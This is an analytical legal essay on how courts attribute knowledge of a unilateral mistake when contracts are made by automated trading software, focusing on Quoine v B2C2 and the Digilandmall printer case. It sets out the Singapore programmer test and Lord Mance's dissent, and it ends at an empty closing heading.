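# Whose knowledge and intent count when an autonomous trading or contracting system errs

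## How a contract can be undone for a mistake, and how a machine makes one

Contract law rarely lets people out of a bargain because they made a mistake. In England, Singapore and other countries whose law derives from English court decisions, one of the few exceptions is unilateral mistake: one party gets something important wrong, and the other party knows it, or in some legal systems ought to know it. Judges developed the rule for people dealing in person or by letter, and it is hard to apply to trading software. Suppose one firm's program offers an asset overnight at many times its market price, and another firm's program accepts. Any human dealer would have queried the price, but nobody at either firm learns of the trade until morning. If the losing firm asks a court to undo the contract, the court must decide what the winning firm knew when the contract was made, although nobody there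 yet knew it existed.

### Outward agreement and the known mistake

Courts judge whether someone agreed to a contract by his conduct. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), Blackburn J said that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side contracts on that belief, he is bound, whatever he privately meant. The usual justification is commercial certainty. If sellers could cancel by proving that they had privately meant something else, no buyer could be sure of having bought anything.

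That justification no longer holds when the buyer knows that the seller did not mean what they wrote. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyer accepted and tried to hold them to it. Earlier negotiations had used prices per piece, as was usual in the trade, and the court found that the buyer must have known of the mistake, and did know of it, so there was no contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal adopted a textbook account on which this result does not really depart from the outward view. On that account, the judge still reads the offer as its recipient had reason to understand it, and the buyer in *Hartog* had every reason to understand that the sellers had made a mistake.

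Knowing that the other party is mistaken is not always enough to undo a contract, and *Smith v Hughes* is the standard illustration. A farmer showed a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of new oats, and the trainer agreed to buy, but then refused the oats because he wanted old ones. The appeal judges held that if the farmer believed only that the trainer thought the oats were old, the contract stood, because a seller need not correct a buyer's misjudgement of the goods. But if the farmer believed that the trainer took him to be *promising* old oats, the trainer was mistaken about a term of the contract, and the farmer could not enforce it. The judges ordered a new trial because the trial judge's direction to the jury had blurred the two beliefs.

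The distinction can produce harsh results. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim for demurrage, the charge for keeping a ship too long in port. Its employee had calculated the sum as if unloading had finished on 13 October 2006, when it finished on 24 October. An employee on the other side noticed the error before the settlement and kept quiet. The English High Court still held the company to the settlement, because the date was only the company's reason for agreeing to the figure and not a term of the agreement.

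### A printer for S$66

Singapore's leading case on contractual mistake, the Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), concerned a wrong price, and price is a clear example of a contract term. The seller was an online dealer in computer equipment. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a related company was working on a training template when he accidentally changed the advertised price of a Hewlett Packard colour laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66, and its description to "55". The dealer's staff did not notice until the morning of 13 January, when a would-be customer asked whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six of them, who had ordered 1,606 between them in the early hours of 13 January, sued when the dealer refused to deliver.

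Much of the evidence of what the buyers knew came from their own messages and searches. A friend told the first buyer in an online chat that he thought someone had posted the wrong price. Asked how many he meant to get, the buyer answered "as many as I can!" He later e-mailed 54 friends and business associates to say he did not know whether the price was an error. Several of the others looked the printer up elsewhere and found that it normally sold for about US$2,000. They said they had been thinking about profit and the possibility of a mistake had never occurred to them. The trial judge did not believe them, because nobody can work out the profit on a S$66 printer without learning what it is worth. The fifth buyer, a practising lawyer, had sent the third research on what other companies did after similar errors online.

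The sixth buyer had not looked at anything himself. His brother, the third buyer, woke him at about three in the morning, and he asked his brother to order some printers for him. The brother ordered 330. On appeal, the judges treated the brother as the sixth buyer's agent, so whatever the brother knew counted as the sixth buyer's knowledge. Counting one person's act or state of mind as another's in law is called attribution.

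The appeal judges left the trial judge's findings of actual knowledge in place, and the purchases failed. Few people will admit to such knowledge, but the judges explained that a court may infer what a person in fact knew from the circumstances, including the person's experience and what a reasonable person would have realised in the same situation. It is enough that the person was probably aware of the error. Wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, also counts as actual knowledge. The judges declined to fix the point at which a buyer must stop and make inquiries. They accepted that there must be a "real reason to suppose the existence of a mistake", Mance J's phrase in a 1996 English judgment, and added that the buyer must actually have been aware of that reason.

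Constructive knowledge does not have that last requirement. A party has it if a reasonable person in the same position would have known of the mistake, even if nobody can prove that the party did. In practice, actual and constructive knowledge can be hard to tell apart, because what a reasonable person would have known is both the test for constructive knowledge and evidence of actual knowledge.

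### Two routes in Singapore, perhaps one in England

The trial judge in the printer case thought constructive knowledge was enough to make a contract void. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed and separated two routes to undoing a contract, one under the common law and one under equity. Common law here has its narrow sense of the older, stricter body of judge-made rules. Courts developed equity to relieve people where those rules caused injustice.

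At common law, a party who wants to escape a contract must show that it was mistaken about a fundamental term and that the other side actually knew of the mistake. The contract is then void, meaning it never existed. In equity, constructive knowledge is enough, but only if the other side also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until a court sets it aside. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether equity can also help with a mistake about circumstances, like the one in *Statoil*.

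Whether a contract is void or voidable matters most to outsiders. Suppose one of the six buyers had received his printers and resold them to a shop that knew nothing of the error. If the first sale was void, nobody can acquire rights under it, and the shop suffers for a mistake it had no part in. If the sale was voidable, a court can consider the shop's position before granting relief, and can attach terms. The judges gave this as their reason for keeping the common-law route narrow and leaving doubtful cases to equity.

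Deliberately keeping a suspicion of a mistake from the other party can be unconscionable. Carelessness is not, because people negotiating a contract owe each other no duty of care. The fourth buyer, for example, telephoned the dealer later that day to confirm his orders, which arguably pointed to good faith, and the appeal judges had a slight reservation about the finding that he actually knew of the mistake. But they had no doubt that he suspected one. He could have waited until morning to ask, but he ordered anyway. The judges said equity ought to set his purchases aside even if he had no actual knowledge.

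The equitable route allows for constructive knowledge, which a party may not actually have had, yet the judges in the printer case also held that a party can behave unconscionably only in the light of what it does know. In *Quoine* the Singapore Court of Appeal acknowledged this tension but did not resolve it. In practice, equity seems to apply to people like the fourth buyer, whose suspicion a court can establish even if it is unclear whether they knew of the mistake. A party who failed to notice what any sensible person would have noticed keeps the bargain under either route, which gives considerable protection to a firm whose program trades while its staff sleep.

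English law may not have the second route. In *Great Peace Shipping* (2002) the English Court of Appeal rejected any separate power in equity to set contracts aside for common mistake, where both parties make the same error. Some English judges afterwards assumed that a power over unilateral mistake had survived. By 2020 the Singapore judges read the English authorities as being, on balance, against such a power, and as doubting that it would extend beyond mistakes about terms even if it existed. It was also unsettled how much knowledge the English common-law rule requires. The 1999 edition of *Chitty on Contracts*, a leading practitioners' text, left open whether the other party must actually know of the mistake or whether it is enough that a reasonable person would have seen it. Canadian judges tend to merge law and equity and have often granted relief on constructive knowledge. The High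 Court of Australia treats relief for unilateral mistake as equitable, and in *Taylor v Johnson* (1983) it released a landowner who had sold about ten acres for $15,000 in the belief that the price was $15,000 an acre.

### Contracts that nobody knows about

In the printer case, the seller's side of the bargain was already automated. The dealer's system recorded each order as a "successful transaction" and e-mailed a confirmation within minutes, and nobody disputed that this was, on its face, enough to make a contract. The automation caused no difficulty over knowledge because the dealer had made the mistake, so the knowledge that mattered was that of the buyers, who were people placing the orders themselves.

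English judges had dealt with contracting machines long before, in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), where a machine took a customer's money and issued a ticket. Lord Denning reasoned that the proprietor makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to receive money, and that the customer accepts by putting the money in. The proprietor consents by setting up the machine, so he need not be present or know about the customer at the time.

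The High Court applied this reasoning to software in a tax dispute. Software Solutions Partners supplied programs through which insurance brokers dealt with insurers. Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007) reports that the customs authorities ruled that the company's services did not qualify for exemption from value added tax. The argument depended partly on what the software did. A broker typed in a customer's details, and the program calculated quotes from the insurers' pre-agreed criteria and decided whether the risk was acceptable, without referring back to any insurer. Once the customer agreed to the price and terms, the program produced the policy. The court held that an insurer who used the system had invited brokers to contract through it and had undertaken to be bound by the policies it generated, even when unaware of them. The insurer's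 standing offer became a contract when the acceptance reached the software company's system.

Here a program selected among risks and priced them, which is more than taking coins at a fixed price. It still worked within limits that each insurer had set in advance, so the court could trace its output to the insurer's consent. In *Quoine* the Singapore Court of Appeal extended the analysis to trades with a program on each side, and held that a contract forms when one algorithm accepts the other's offer. The point is no longer controversial in England either. The Law Commission concluded its *Smart contracts* project in November 2021 by advising the government that existing law in England and Wales can support legal contracts that run automatically as computer programs.

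Formation is easy to establish because the outward test doesn't require anyone to think at the moment of contract. Unilateral mistake does, because both Singapore routes require somebody who knew, or at least should have known, of the mistake.

### The people whose minds might count

The program itself cannot fill the gap. *AI and the Law* (Law Commission, 2025) starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and that where a rule requires knowledge, only the relevant person's knowledge counts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, began from the same premise. On 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that existing English principles can generally deal with harm from AI. However, its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private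 law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only non-deliberate harms, which leaves out many of the cases in which intent decides the outcome. The sixth printer buyer had to answer for his brother's knowledge because his brother was a person and could know something. A program has no such knowledge for a court to attribute, so the knowledge has to come from one of the people around it.

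Several people or firms may be involved in an autonomous system. The programmer wrote the rules it follows. The operator runs it from day to day and can switch it off. The deployer is the person or firm that uses the system in its own business and for whom the system acts. An AI system also has a developer, the organisation that trained or built it. "User" often means the deployer, but it can also mean a customer or broker who deals through the system. One person may hold several of these roles, or a different company may hold each. The Law Commission adds the businesses that prepare training data, build a model into another product or sell the result, any of which may be in another country.

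The insurance software shows how knowledge can be divided among the people behind a system. The programmers knew how the code calculated a quote, while the insurers had decided which risks to accept. Fu, in *Algorithmic Contracts*, uses the case to separate the technical job of writing a program from the commercial job of setting the terms on which it will deal. Complex trading programs usually have many programmers, who work over long periods on instructions from employers or clients and may know little about the market in which the program will trade. Some firms buy software off the shelf from a supplier that has never heard of the eventual counterparty, and Fu thinks it absurd to look for knowledge of a mistake in the minds of that supplier's programmers. In *Quoine*, by contrast, one man had designed almost all of the winning firm's software, chosen the price at issue and served as a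 director.

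## The Quoine trades and the search for the programmer's knowledge

That man was Maxime Boonen, who had worked at Google and then Goldman Sachs before he co-founded B2C2. B2C2 was an English company that traded cryptocurrencies as a market maker, which means it offered to buy and sell at the same time, at slightly different prices, and earned the difference. In April 2017 its software was trading on 15 exchanges around the clock. The company's only human traders were its two founders, who watched the trades between 8 am and 6 pm Greenwich time.

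One of the 15 exchanges belonged to Quoine, a Singapore company that also traded on it as a market maker. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades there, so if it stopped posting prices, hardly anyone else would be posting them. The fullest account of how Quoine came to stop is in the trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), from the Singapore International Commercial Court.

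### Six days without new prices

Quoine's market making depended on software called the Quoter Program, which collected prices from four other exchanges and used them to place orders on Quoine's own. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems as a security measure, but by an oversight nobody updated the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). Quoine received no warning because the notification for such errors was switched off, and it did not discover the fault until after the disputed trades.

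Older orders from Quoine and others were still on the order book, the electronic list of offers to buy and sell. Trading in this currency pair was light, and the old orders lasted until 19 April. By that evening the book was, in Lozada's words, "abnormally thin".

A thin book was dangerous for margin traders, who trade with borrowed funds. Pulsar Trading Capital and Mr Yu Tomita had both borrowed ETH from Quoine and would eventually have to buy ETH to repay it. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal, the exchange's software monitored such loans by repeatedly estimating each trader's profit or loss, simulating the repayment purchase against the offers then on the book. If a trader has borrowed 100 ETH and sold them at 0.04 BTC each, and the remaining offers average 0.05 BTC, the simulated loss is 1 BTC. If the cheap offers have gone and the rest average 1 BTC, the simulated loss is 96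 BTC, even if ETH still costs 0.04 BTC on every other exchange.

At 11.31 pm the software calculated that Pulsar's collateral was too small for its loan and began buying ETH on Pulsar's behalf to close its position. It did the same for Tomita at 11.53 pm. These purchases were market orders, which specify a quantity but no price, so the exchange fills them from the cheapest available offer upward. Pulsar's first purchases cost 0.03949 BTC per ETH, close to the going rate of about 0.04. The last of Quoine's own old offers sold at 0.04233 BTC. After that, the software bought from other traders at prices from 0.05 to 1 BTC, including from one offer that Pulsar itself had posted at 0.07.

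B2C2's software was not offering any ETH at this stage because it had recently sold a lot on other exchanges and was programmed to limit its risk. When it resumed at 11.52 pm, there were too few orders on the book to calculate a normal price, so it used one that Boonen had written into the code. It offered ETH at 9.99999 and 10 BTC, and the exchange accepted these offers because no cheaper ones were left.

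B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH in this way for 3,092.517116 BTC, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04 BTC each. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges 13, but they gave the same totals. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC in its account, but the exchange debited it more than 3,000 BTC because its software did not check whether a customer could pay before closing the customer's position. Lozada admitted in evidence that this was a design flaw.

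Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, with Pulsar's strong encouragement, and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible. A central part of Quoine's defence was unilateral mistake. Quoine argued that Pulsar and Tomita had bought at these prices by mistake, that B2C2 knew or should have known this, and that the trades were therefore void or voidable.

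### Why the fallback price was 10 bitcoin

Boonen's software calculated its prices in a chain of steps. The first step read the 20 best orders on an exchange, ignored the very small ones and produced a price, which the later steps adjusted. If the order book was empty, the first step had nothing to work from and the whole chain would fail. Boonen could have let the program stop when this happened, but he wanted it to run without supervision. He therefore had it add artificial prices, known as deep prices, to its internal copy of the order book so that it always had something to calculate from.

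Somebody on the exchange might accept an offer based on a deep price, so Boonen wanted a figure that B2C2 "would not regret". For sales, he began with a number close to infinity. He later replaced it with a smaller but still very large number that applied to every currency pair B2C2 traded, and for ETH this worked out at around 50 BTC. On 16 June 2016, ten months before the outage, he gave each pair its own deep price and set the one for ETH at 10 BTC.

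Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, thought the reductions suggested a plan. Exchanges may reject offers at absurd prices, so a lower deep price was more likely to be accepted and find a buyer. Boonen agreed that he had wanted exchanges to accept the orders, but he gave other reasons for the change. B2C2 had started trading bitcoin against the South African rand, which was more volatile than the dollar, and he no longer thought one figure could suit every pair. He also used the deep price as a safety limit, in case the real market price moved violently or another part of his code had a bug. At 50 BTC, the limit was so far from any real price that it would probably never take effect.

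Kapoor also pointed out that the software treated buying and selling differently. It blocked very small orders, which in his simulation kept the deep price for buying ETH, 0.00001 BTC, from reaching the exchange. For sales, it capped the amount of ETH in an order but valued that ETH at an internal benchmark of US$50, whatever the asking price. Nothing limited how much bitcoin B2C2 might receive. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, found that the minimum size served to keep trivial orders off the exchange, while the cap protected B2C2 from trading large amounts of ETH, which Boonen regarded as the more volatile currency. A cap on B2C2's receipts would have protected the buyers at B2C2's expense.

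The most suspicious fact was that B2C2 changed some of its code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's password error. Kapoor, who had not been able to see the change itself, suggested that B2C2 had noticed the shortage of orders and started quoting more often to exploit it. B2C2's expert analysed the trading data and concluded that the software had quoted at the same frequency before and after that date. Boonen said the change was a routine adjustment to how the software balanced its holdings, and Thorley believed him.

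Thorley found Boonen an honest witness. He found that Boonen knew the order book might empty and that his software would then offer ETH at the deep price. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and never considered in any detail how one might come about. If one did, he wanted B2C2 to make a profit. He would have realised that somebody's error, possibly his own, was one possible cause, but he did not think it was the only one. He had not thought about margin traders. Thorley concluded that the programming was opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

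Quoine relied heavily on Boonen's remark in cross-examination that the deep price was for "when the unfathomable actually crystallises". It argued that a man who thought of the price that way must have known that a serious error was the likely cause of any trade at that price. Thorley was not persuaded, although he called the question of what Boonen knew the most troubling part of the case. The evidence leaves some room for doubt. The software needed a fallback price to keep running, but that price did not have to be nearly as high as 10 BTC. Boonen chose the figure to protect B2C2, and he accepted that he hoped to profit if anyone paid it. But he chose it ten months before the outage, for an exchange on which B2C2 did not begin full trading until January 2017, which makes a scheme aimed at Quoine's customers hard to believe.

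### Looking past the firms to the programmer

Before he could decide whether B2C2 knew of a mistake, Thorley had to settle whose knowledge counted as B2C2's, and as of when. Quoine asked him to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange that night, and to consider what they would have known and agreed. On that approach Quoine would almost certainly have won, since nobody standing in front of a seller would pay 250 times the market price without asking why. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contract could count, in which case it would win, because no one there knew about the trades until they were over.

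Thorley rejected both arguments. He thought the imaginary meeting was "wholly artificial" because everyone involved had chosen to trade without meetings. Against B2C2, he reasoned that a court wanting to know the purpose behind what a kitchen blender did can ask the cook who filled it and pressed the button. But the person who switches on a trading program may have had no part in deciding what it will do. The programmer decided that, so Thorley looked to Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the code. Quoine had proposed this as a further argument, on the theory that the programs were the firms' legal agents. Thorley accepted this conclusion without adopting the theory, and declined to say what the legal relationship is between a program and the people who control it.

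On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They included the Chief Justice of Singapore and, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) points out, a former Chief Justice of Australia. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

Goh Yihan, a law professor whom the Singapore Court of Appeal had appointed to assist it, suggested starting with how the contracts had formed, and the majority did so. Each side had agreed to be bound by whatever its program did within its programmed limits, without knowing whether a contract would result or on what terms. The parties could have bargained for a right to review trades before they became binding, but did not. The majority saw no principled reason to give them that right afterwards by asking what they would have done if they had seen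 the price.

The court could not rely on the traders' own knowledge, because they had none. But both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that a court can therefore work backwards from the output to the person who decided what the program would do with each input. For example, it can trace B2C2's offer of ETH at 10 BTC to a number in the code and ask Boonen why he put it there.

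Looking to the programmer's knowledge therefore depends heavily on the program being deterministic. Thorley had called B2C2's software "largely" deterministic, while the majority called it deterministic without qualification. The difference did not matter in this case because Boonen had typed in the disputed price himself.

### How can a programmer know of a mistake nobody has made yet?

Boonen set the price in June 2016, and the buyers' mistake happened in April 2017. Lawyers commenting on Thorley's decision thought this gap was a serious problem. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, in *Mapping the Landscape* (2019), asked how a programmer's state of mind when writing code could include knowledge of a later mistake. They suggested that the law might treat that state of mind as continuing until the trade, provided nobody had since changed the code in a way inconsistent with it. On this view, if the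 programmer had the relevant *sort* of mistake in mind, it would not matter that this instance occurred after the last human input.

In *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), Mik and Kelvin Low were more critical. They argued that a firm trading by algorithm does not know that it is making a contract, so it cannot know of the other side's mistake, "however egregious". On that reasoning alone, every such firm would be immune from the law of unilateral mistake, which they said could not be right. But they also thought it unrealistic to look back to the programmer and treat him as if he had foreseen the error.

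The majority on appeal accepted that programmers cannot predict the future, but said they need to foresee only the kind of mistake, not the particular one. The judges set out the programmer test, under which a court considers whether, when writing the program, the programmer knew or should have known that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

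It is a good answer to the Nostradamus objection, because people can set traps without knowing who will fall into them. Suppose a programmer expects other firms' programs to buy blindly when an exchange loses its price feed, so he writes a rule that offers ETH at 250 times the market price whenever that happens. The test would catch him even though he does not know when the feed will fail or who will buy, because he knows that anyone who does buy will have made a mistake.

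As WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes, the majority also extended the period during which knowledge counts. Thorley had considered only the programmer's state of mind when the code was written. The majority held that the period runs from programming until the contract forms, and that the knowledge of anyone running the algorithm counts as well as the programmer's. If Boonen had found out on 15 April that Quoine's prices had failed, and had left his software running in order to profit, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2 under the majority's rule but not under Thorley's.

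The standard is stricter for the programming stage than for the months that follow. When judging the code, a court can consider what the programmer *ought* to have contemplated. For the later period, the majority referred to knowledge "actually acquired" and to what the parties did. A firm that should have noticed an emptying order book but did not is apparently safe. Deliberately avoiding finding out would not protect it, because wilful blindness counts as actual knowledge, but the test gives it little reason to watch its program closely.

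The programmer test also differs from the ordinary law that the majority said it was applying. At common law, actual knowledge is enough, without proof of an intention to exploit the mistake. The judges in the printer case had said that phrases such as "taking advantage" and "snapping up" merely described how courts had concluded that a buyer knew. The programmer test makes taking advantage a separate requirement. It also combines actual and constructive knowledge in one question, although Singapore law treats them separately, with different consequences.

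The majority's wording was inconsistent. In one paragraph, the programmer must have known, or ought to have known, that the offer would "only ever" be accepted by mistake. In the next, it is enough that he contemplated, or ought to have contemplated, that a mistake "might arise", and designed the algorithm to exploit it. A programmer who can think of one honest reason for somebody to pay the price, such as panic buying in a volatile market, would easily avoid a finding of knowledge under the first version. Under the second, he would still have to explain what he was trying to gain from other people's errors.

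### Applying the test to Boonen

On appeal, Quoine argued that Boonen's main reason for programming the deep price was to profit from other traders' errors. The majority, who had not heard the witnesses, did not accept this and saw no basis for overturning Thorley's findings. Boonen had not considered how margin loans worked, so he could not have planned to exploit the forced purchases that an outage would set off. He had programmed the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and he had not thought a sale at that price was a real possibility.

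The judges then considered what B2C2 had learned between the programming and the trades. Quoine had no evidence that B2C2 had learned anything in that time. Thorley had accepted Boonen's explanation that he had no reason to look at this market, which was small and one of up to ten on some of the 15 exchanges. Boonen e-mailed Quoine the next morning, but the contracts had already formed, so the e-mail fell outside the relevant period. The majority concluded that Boonen had neither actual nor constructive knowledge of the buyers' mistake. They therefore held that B2C2 had not acted unconscionably, and Quoine failed in equity as well as at common law.

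Thorley also found no impropriety because of seven errors and omissions by Quoine, such as the missing warning, the lack of any price limit on forced purchases and the failure to check that customers could pay. Lozada had conceded that Quoine could have taken many of the precautions it omitted. When Singapore's courts consider equitable relief for a mistake, they take the mistaken party's carelessness into account, although it does not rule out relief. Here Quoine had been careless rather than the two traders, but Quoine was the party asking for relief.

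The majority's reasoning about Boonen's knowledge is weaker than the findings about his motives. The majority said he would have had the necessary knowledge only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" that began with the Quoter Program's failure and ended in sales at the deep price. This comes very close to requiring him to foresee a particular chain of events, which they had just said a programmer need not do. Under their own test, the question is simply whether anyone would pay 10 BTC for ETH except by mistake.

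Thorley did address that question, but one part of his answer is difficult to follow. He described the buyers' mistake as believing that no trade would ever take place so far from the market price. Thorley said that Boonen could know they believed this only if he believed it himself. But someone who knows that a belief is mistaken cannot also hold it, and Boonen knew that his software could make such a trade. Thorley's reasoning was sounder when he asked whether Boonen thought the price so abnormal that nobody would pay it except by mistake, and found that he did not. This second version became the programmer test.

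Constructive knowledge received even less attention. The reasonable person's view normally decides the point, but Thorley put that person in "the exact position of Mr Boonen", including Boonen's reasons and motives. He said Quoine would have to show that Boonen's own view was irrational, and accepted that this left no place for constructive knowledge on the facts once he had rejected actual knowledge. The majority defined constructive knowledge in the ordinary way, but when they turned to Boonen they ruled it out together with actual knowledge, without asking separately what a reasonable programmer would have realised. One can accept that Boonen was honest and still think that a reasonable programmer, choosing a price that far above the market, would have asked who was likely to pay it.

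### What the court decided and what it only assumed

This discussion of knowledge assumes that the buyers had made the right kind of mistake, but the majority held that they had not. The evidence of the buyers' beliefs came from Tseung Wai Kit, a co-founder of Pulsar, who said Pulsar had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. B2C2 chose not to cross-examine him, and Thorley accepted his evidence. Thorley therefore looked for the mistake in the mind of a trader for whom the exchange's program was buying, and for knowledge of that mistake in the mind of the person who had programmed the other side's software.

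Thorley treated the buyers' belief about prices as a mistake about a term of the contracts. The majority on appeal agreed that the buyers held this belief but not that it concerned a term. Both programs had worked as written, B2C2's by offering ETH at the price in its code and the exchange's by buying at the best price available. The buyers had been mistaken about the circumstances, because they had assumed that the exchange would not break down. The judges compared them with the company in *Statoil* that settled a shipping claim using the wrong date and had to honour the settlement. If anything, that company had a stronger case, because the other side knew about its error.

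The judges also gave the more general example of a person who accepts an offer because a third party told them something false. If whoever made the offer had nothing to do with the falsehood, the contract stands. On this view, Quoine's failure was like a false statement to its own customers, which might give them a complaint against Quoine but not against B2C2.

This holding could affect more trades than the programmer test does. In the printer case, the seller had advertised a price it never meant to charge, so the mistake was plainly about a term. A trader who places a market order agrees to pay the best price available without naming one, and so can hardly claim to have stated the wrong price. If a buyer's program places market orders and works as designed, the buyer would probably be unable to show a mistake about a term, however absurd the price. The claim would then fail at common law,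 and the court would not need to consider what the other side's programmer knew.

The Singapore Court of Appeal acknowledged that the common-law defence might fail simply because there was no mistake about a term. It still discussed knowledge because it had left open whether equity can also help people who are mistaken about circumstances. The majority therefore assumed that there was an operative mistake. They also assumed, because the parties had not disputed it, that Quoine could rely on a mistake made by Pulsar and Tomita in contracts to which Quoine was not a party.

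These assumptions affect how far the programmer test binds later courts. In systems based on precedent, lower courts must follow the reasoning on which a decision depends, but not remarks the court could have left out. The majority could have rejected the common-law defence once they found no mistake about a term, so a lawyer in a later case could fairly argue that their remarks about the programmer's knowledge were unnecessary on that point, or at most a second reason for the same result. But the majority did not decide whether a mistake about circumstances was enough for the equitable defence, so its failure depended on their finding that B2C2 lacked knowledge and had not behaved unconscionably. The test therefore has its firmest authority in equity, where constructive knowledge matters most, although the judges gave that part of the analysis the least attention.

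A Singapore trial judge would probably still apply the test under both routes. The majority set it out at length and said that, for contracts made by deterministic algorithms, any analysis of knowledge must depend on the programmers' state of mind. Courts in England or Australia may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

B2C2 won its contract claim but did not get the bitcoin back. Thorley refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins because the price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of his judgment that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of compensation for a later hearing. He also found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, but the appeal judges reversed that finding.

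## The dissent: asking what a reasonable trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed with the other four judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal that B2C2 had contracted directly with the two margin traders, that nothing in the exchange's terms allowed Quoine to cancel, and that the traders had made no mistake about a term of their contracts. Quoine therefore had no basis at common law for cancelling. Mance disagreed with the majority about equity, which he thought was flexible enough to cover a fundamental mistake about circumstances. He thought this mistake was fundamental because any human trader who looked at the trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

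### What the programmer test leaves out

Thorley had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. Mance objected that this gave Quoine only two ways to win. It could prove that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, which he could not realistically have done, or that he knew any trade at 10 BTC would result from a mistake. On Thorley's approach, Boonen could defeat the second argument by saying that the price was meant for extraordinary market conditions, even though no such conditions had ever arisen.

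The majority's programmer test addresses only part of Mance's objection. It does not require the programmer to foresee the particular error, but its main wording still requires something very close to the certainty he complained about.

Mance also thought the inquiry left out the most useful facts. The buyer of hare skins in *Hartog* could recognise the mistake because he knew the market at the time. If someone had asked him years earlier whether a seller might one day accept so little, he could honestly have said yes. Judges normally look at the market on the day and ask whether anything in it could explain the price. On 19 April 2017 ETH cost about 0.04 BTC, and nothing had happened to make it worth 250 times as much. A test based on what Boonen thought in June 2016 excludes those facts.

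Mance saw no reason to ignore the market merely because the parties had handed their dealings to computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". Under his test, a court should be able to undo the trades if every reasonable trader on that exchange, told what had happened, would have put them down to a gross and unintended breakdown. He said the answer would be the same whether one imagined the trader learning the facts that night or miraculously in advance.

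Mance defended the use of an imaginary person by pointing out that the law often relies on one. Courts read a contract's words as a reasonable person would have understood them. When someone is accused of dishonestly helping a trustee to break a trust, the court finds out what the helper knew and then applies an objective standard of honesty. This second comparison supports Mance only in part, because the court starts from what the defendant actually knew, whereas the reasonable-trader test uses an imaginary person's knowledge as well as an objective standard. Mance could partly fill that gap with evidence of what B2C2 thought when it did learn the facts.

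### The e-mail at 6.15 in the morning

At 6.15 am on 20 April, Boonen e-mailed Quoine's support team under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Thorley did not mention the e-mail in his judgment, which Mance found curious. Mance thought it revealed Boonen's state of mind on learning of the trades more than any other document did.

In court, Boonen had described a different reaction. He said he was surprised, considered whether the exchange or his own software had made an error, found no sign of one, and concluded that "something incredible" must have happened in the market overnight. Mance thought this belief could not have lasted more than a second, because B2C2's connections to other exchanges would have shown Boonen that nothing like that had happened.

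The majority replied that the e-mail showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts had formed, when the relevant period was over. If anything, they said, it helped him, because a man who had designed his software to exploit such a mistake would hardly have reported a breakdown to the exchange.

Both readings are convincing because they concern different questions. The e-mail is weak evidence of what Boonen expected in June 2016, though it makes a deliberate trap less likely. But it is strong evidence that an informed trader could recognise the error almost as soon as he saw the trades, even if he was wrong about the exact cause. Its importance depends on whether it should matter legally how the trades looked to someone who learned of them too late to stop them.

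The e-mail also allowed Mance to say that B2C2 would actually have recognised the error if anyone there had been watching, since it did so the next morning. He left open the harder question of whether a court should help when a firm *should* have recognised an error but would not have done. The dissent is therefore strongest where the firm itself would have reacted as a reasonable trader would.

### Third parties and the choice of equity

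Like the judges in the printer case, Mance preferred equity to the common law because he wanted to protect innocent outsiders. B2C2's software might have resold the bitcoin at a normal price to somebody who knew nothing about the outage, and a court applying equity could then refuse to set the first sale aside.

Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold just under a third of the bitcoin, about 1,000 coins, on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that these sales prevented Quoine from cancelling, so Mance could treat the case as one in which cancellation would harm nobody. Another firm would probably make that argument, because a market maker that has made further trades in reliance on what it received can lose money if it has to give it back. Fast programs leave little time to cancel before those further trades happen.

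Protecting later buyers also brings back the problem of knowledge, because equity favours someone who paid in good faith without knowing of the defect. *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021), by the law firm Clifford Chance, asks whether a buyer whose program bought automatically could show good faith at all, or whether showing no bad faith would be enough. Mance did not have to answer this, because nobody had raised the position of any later buyer.

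### Keeping a windfall one knows about

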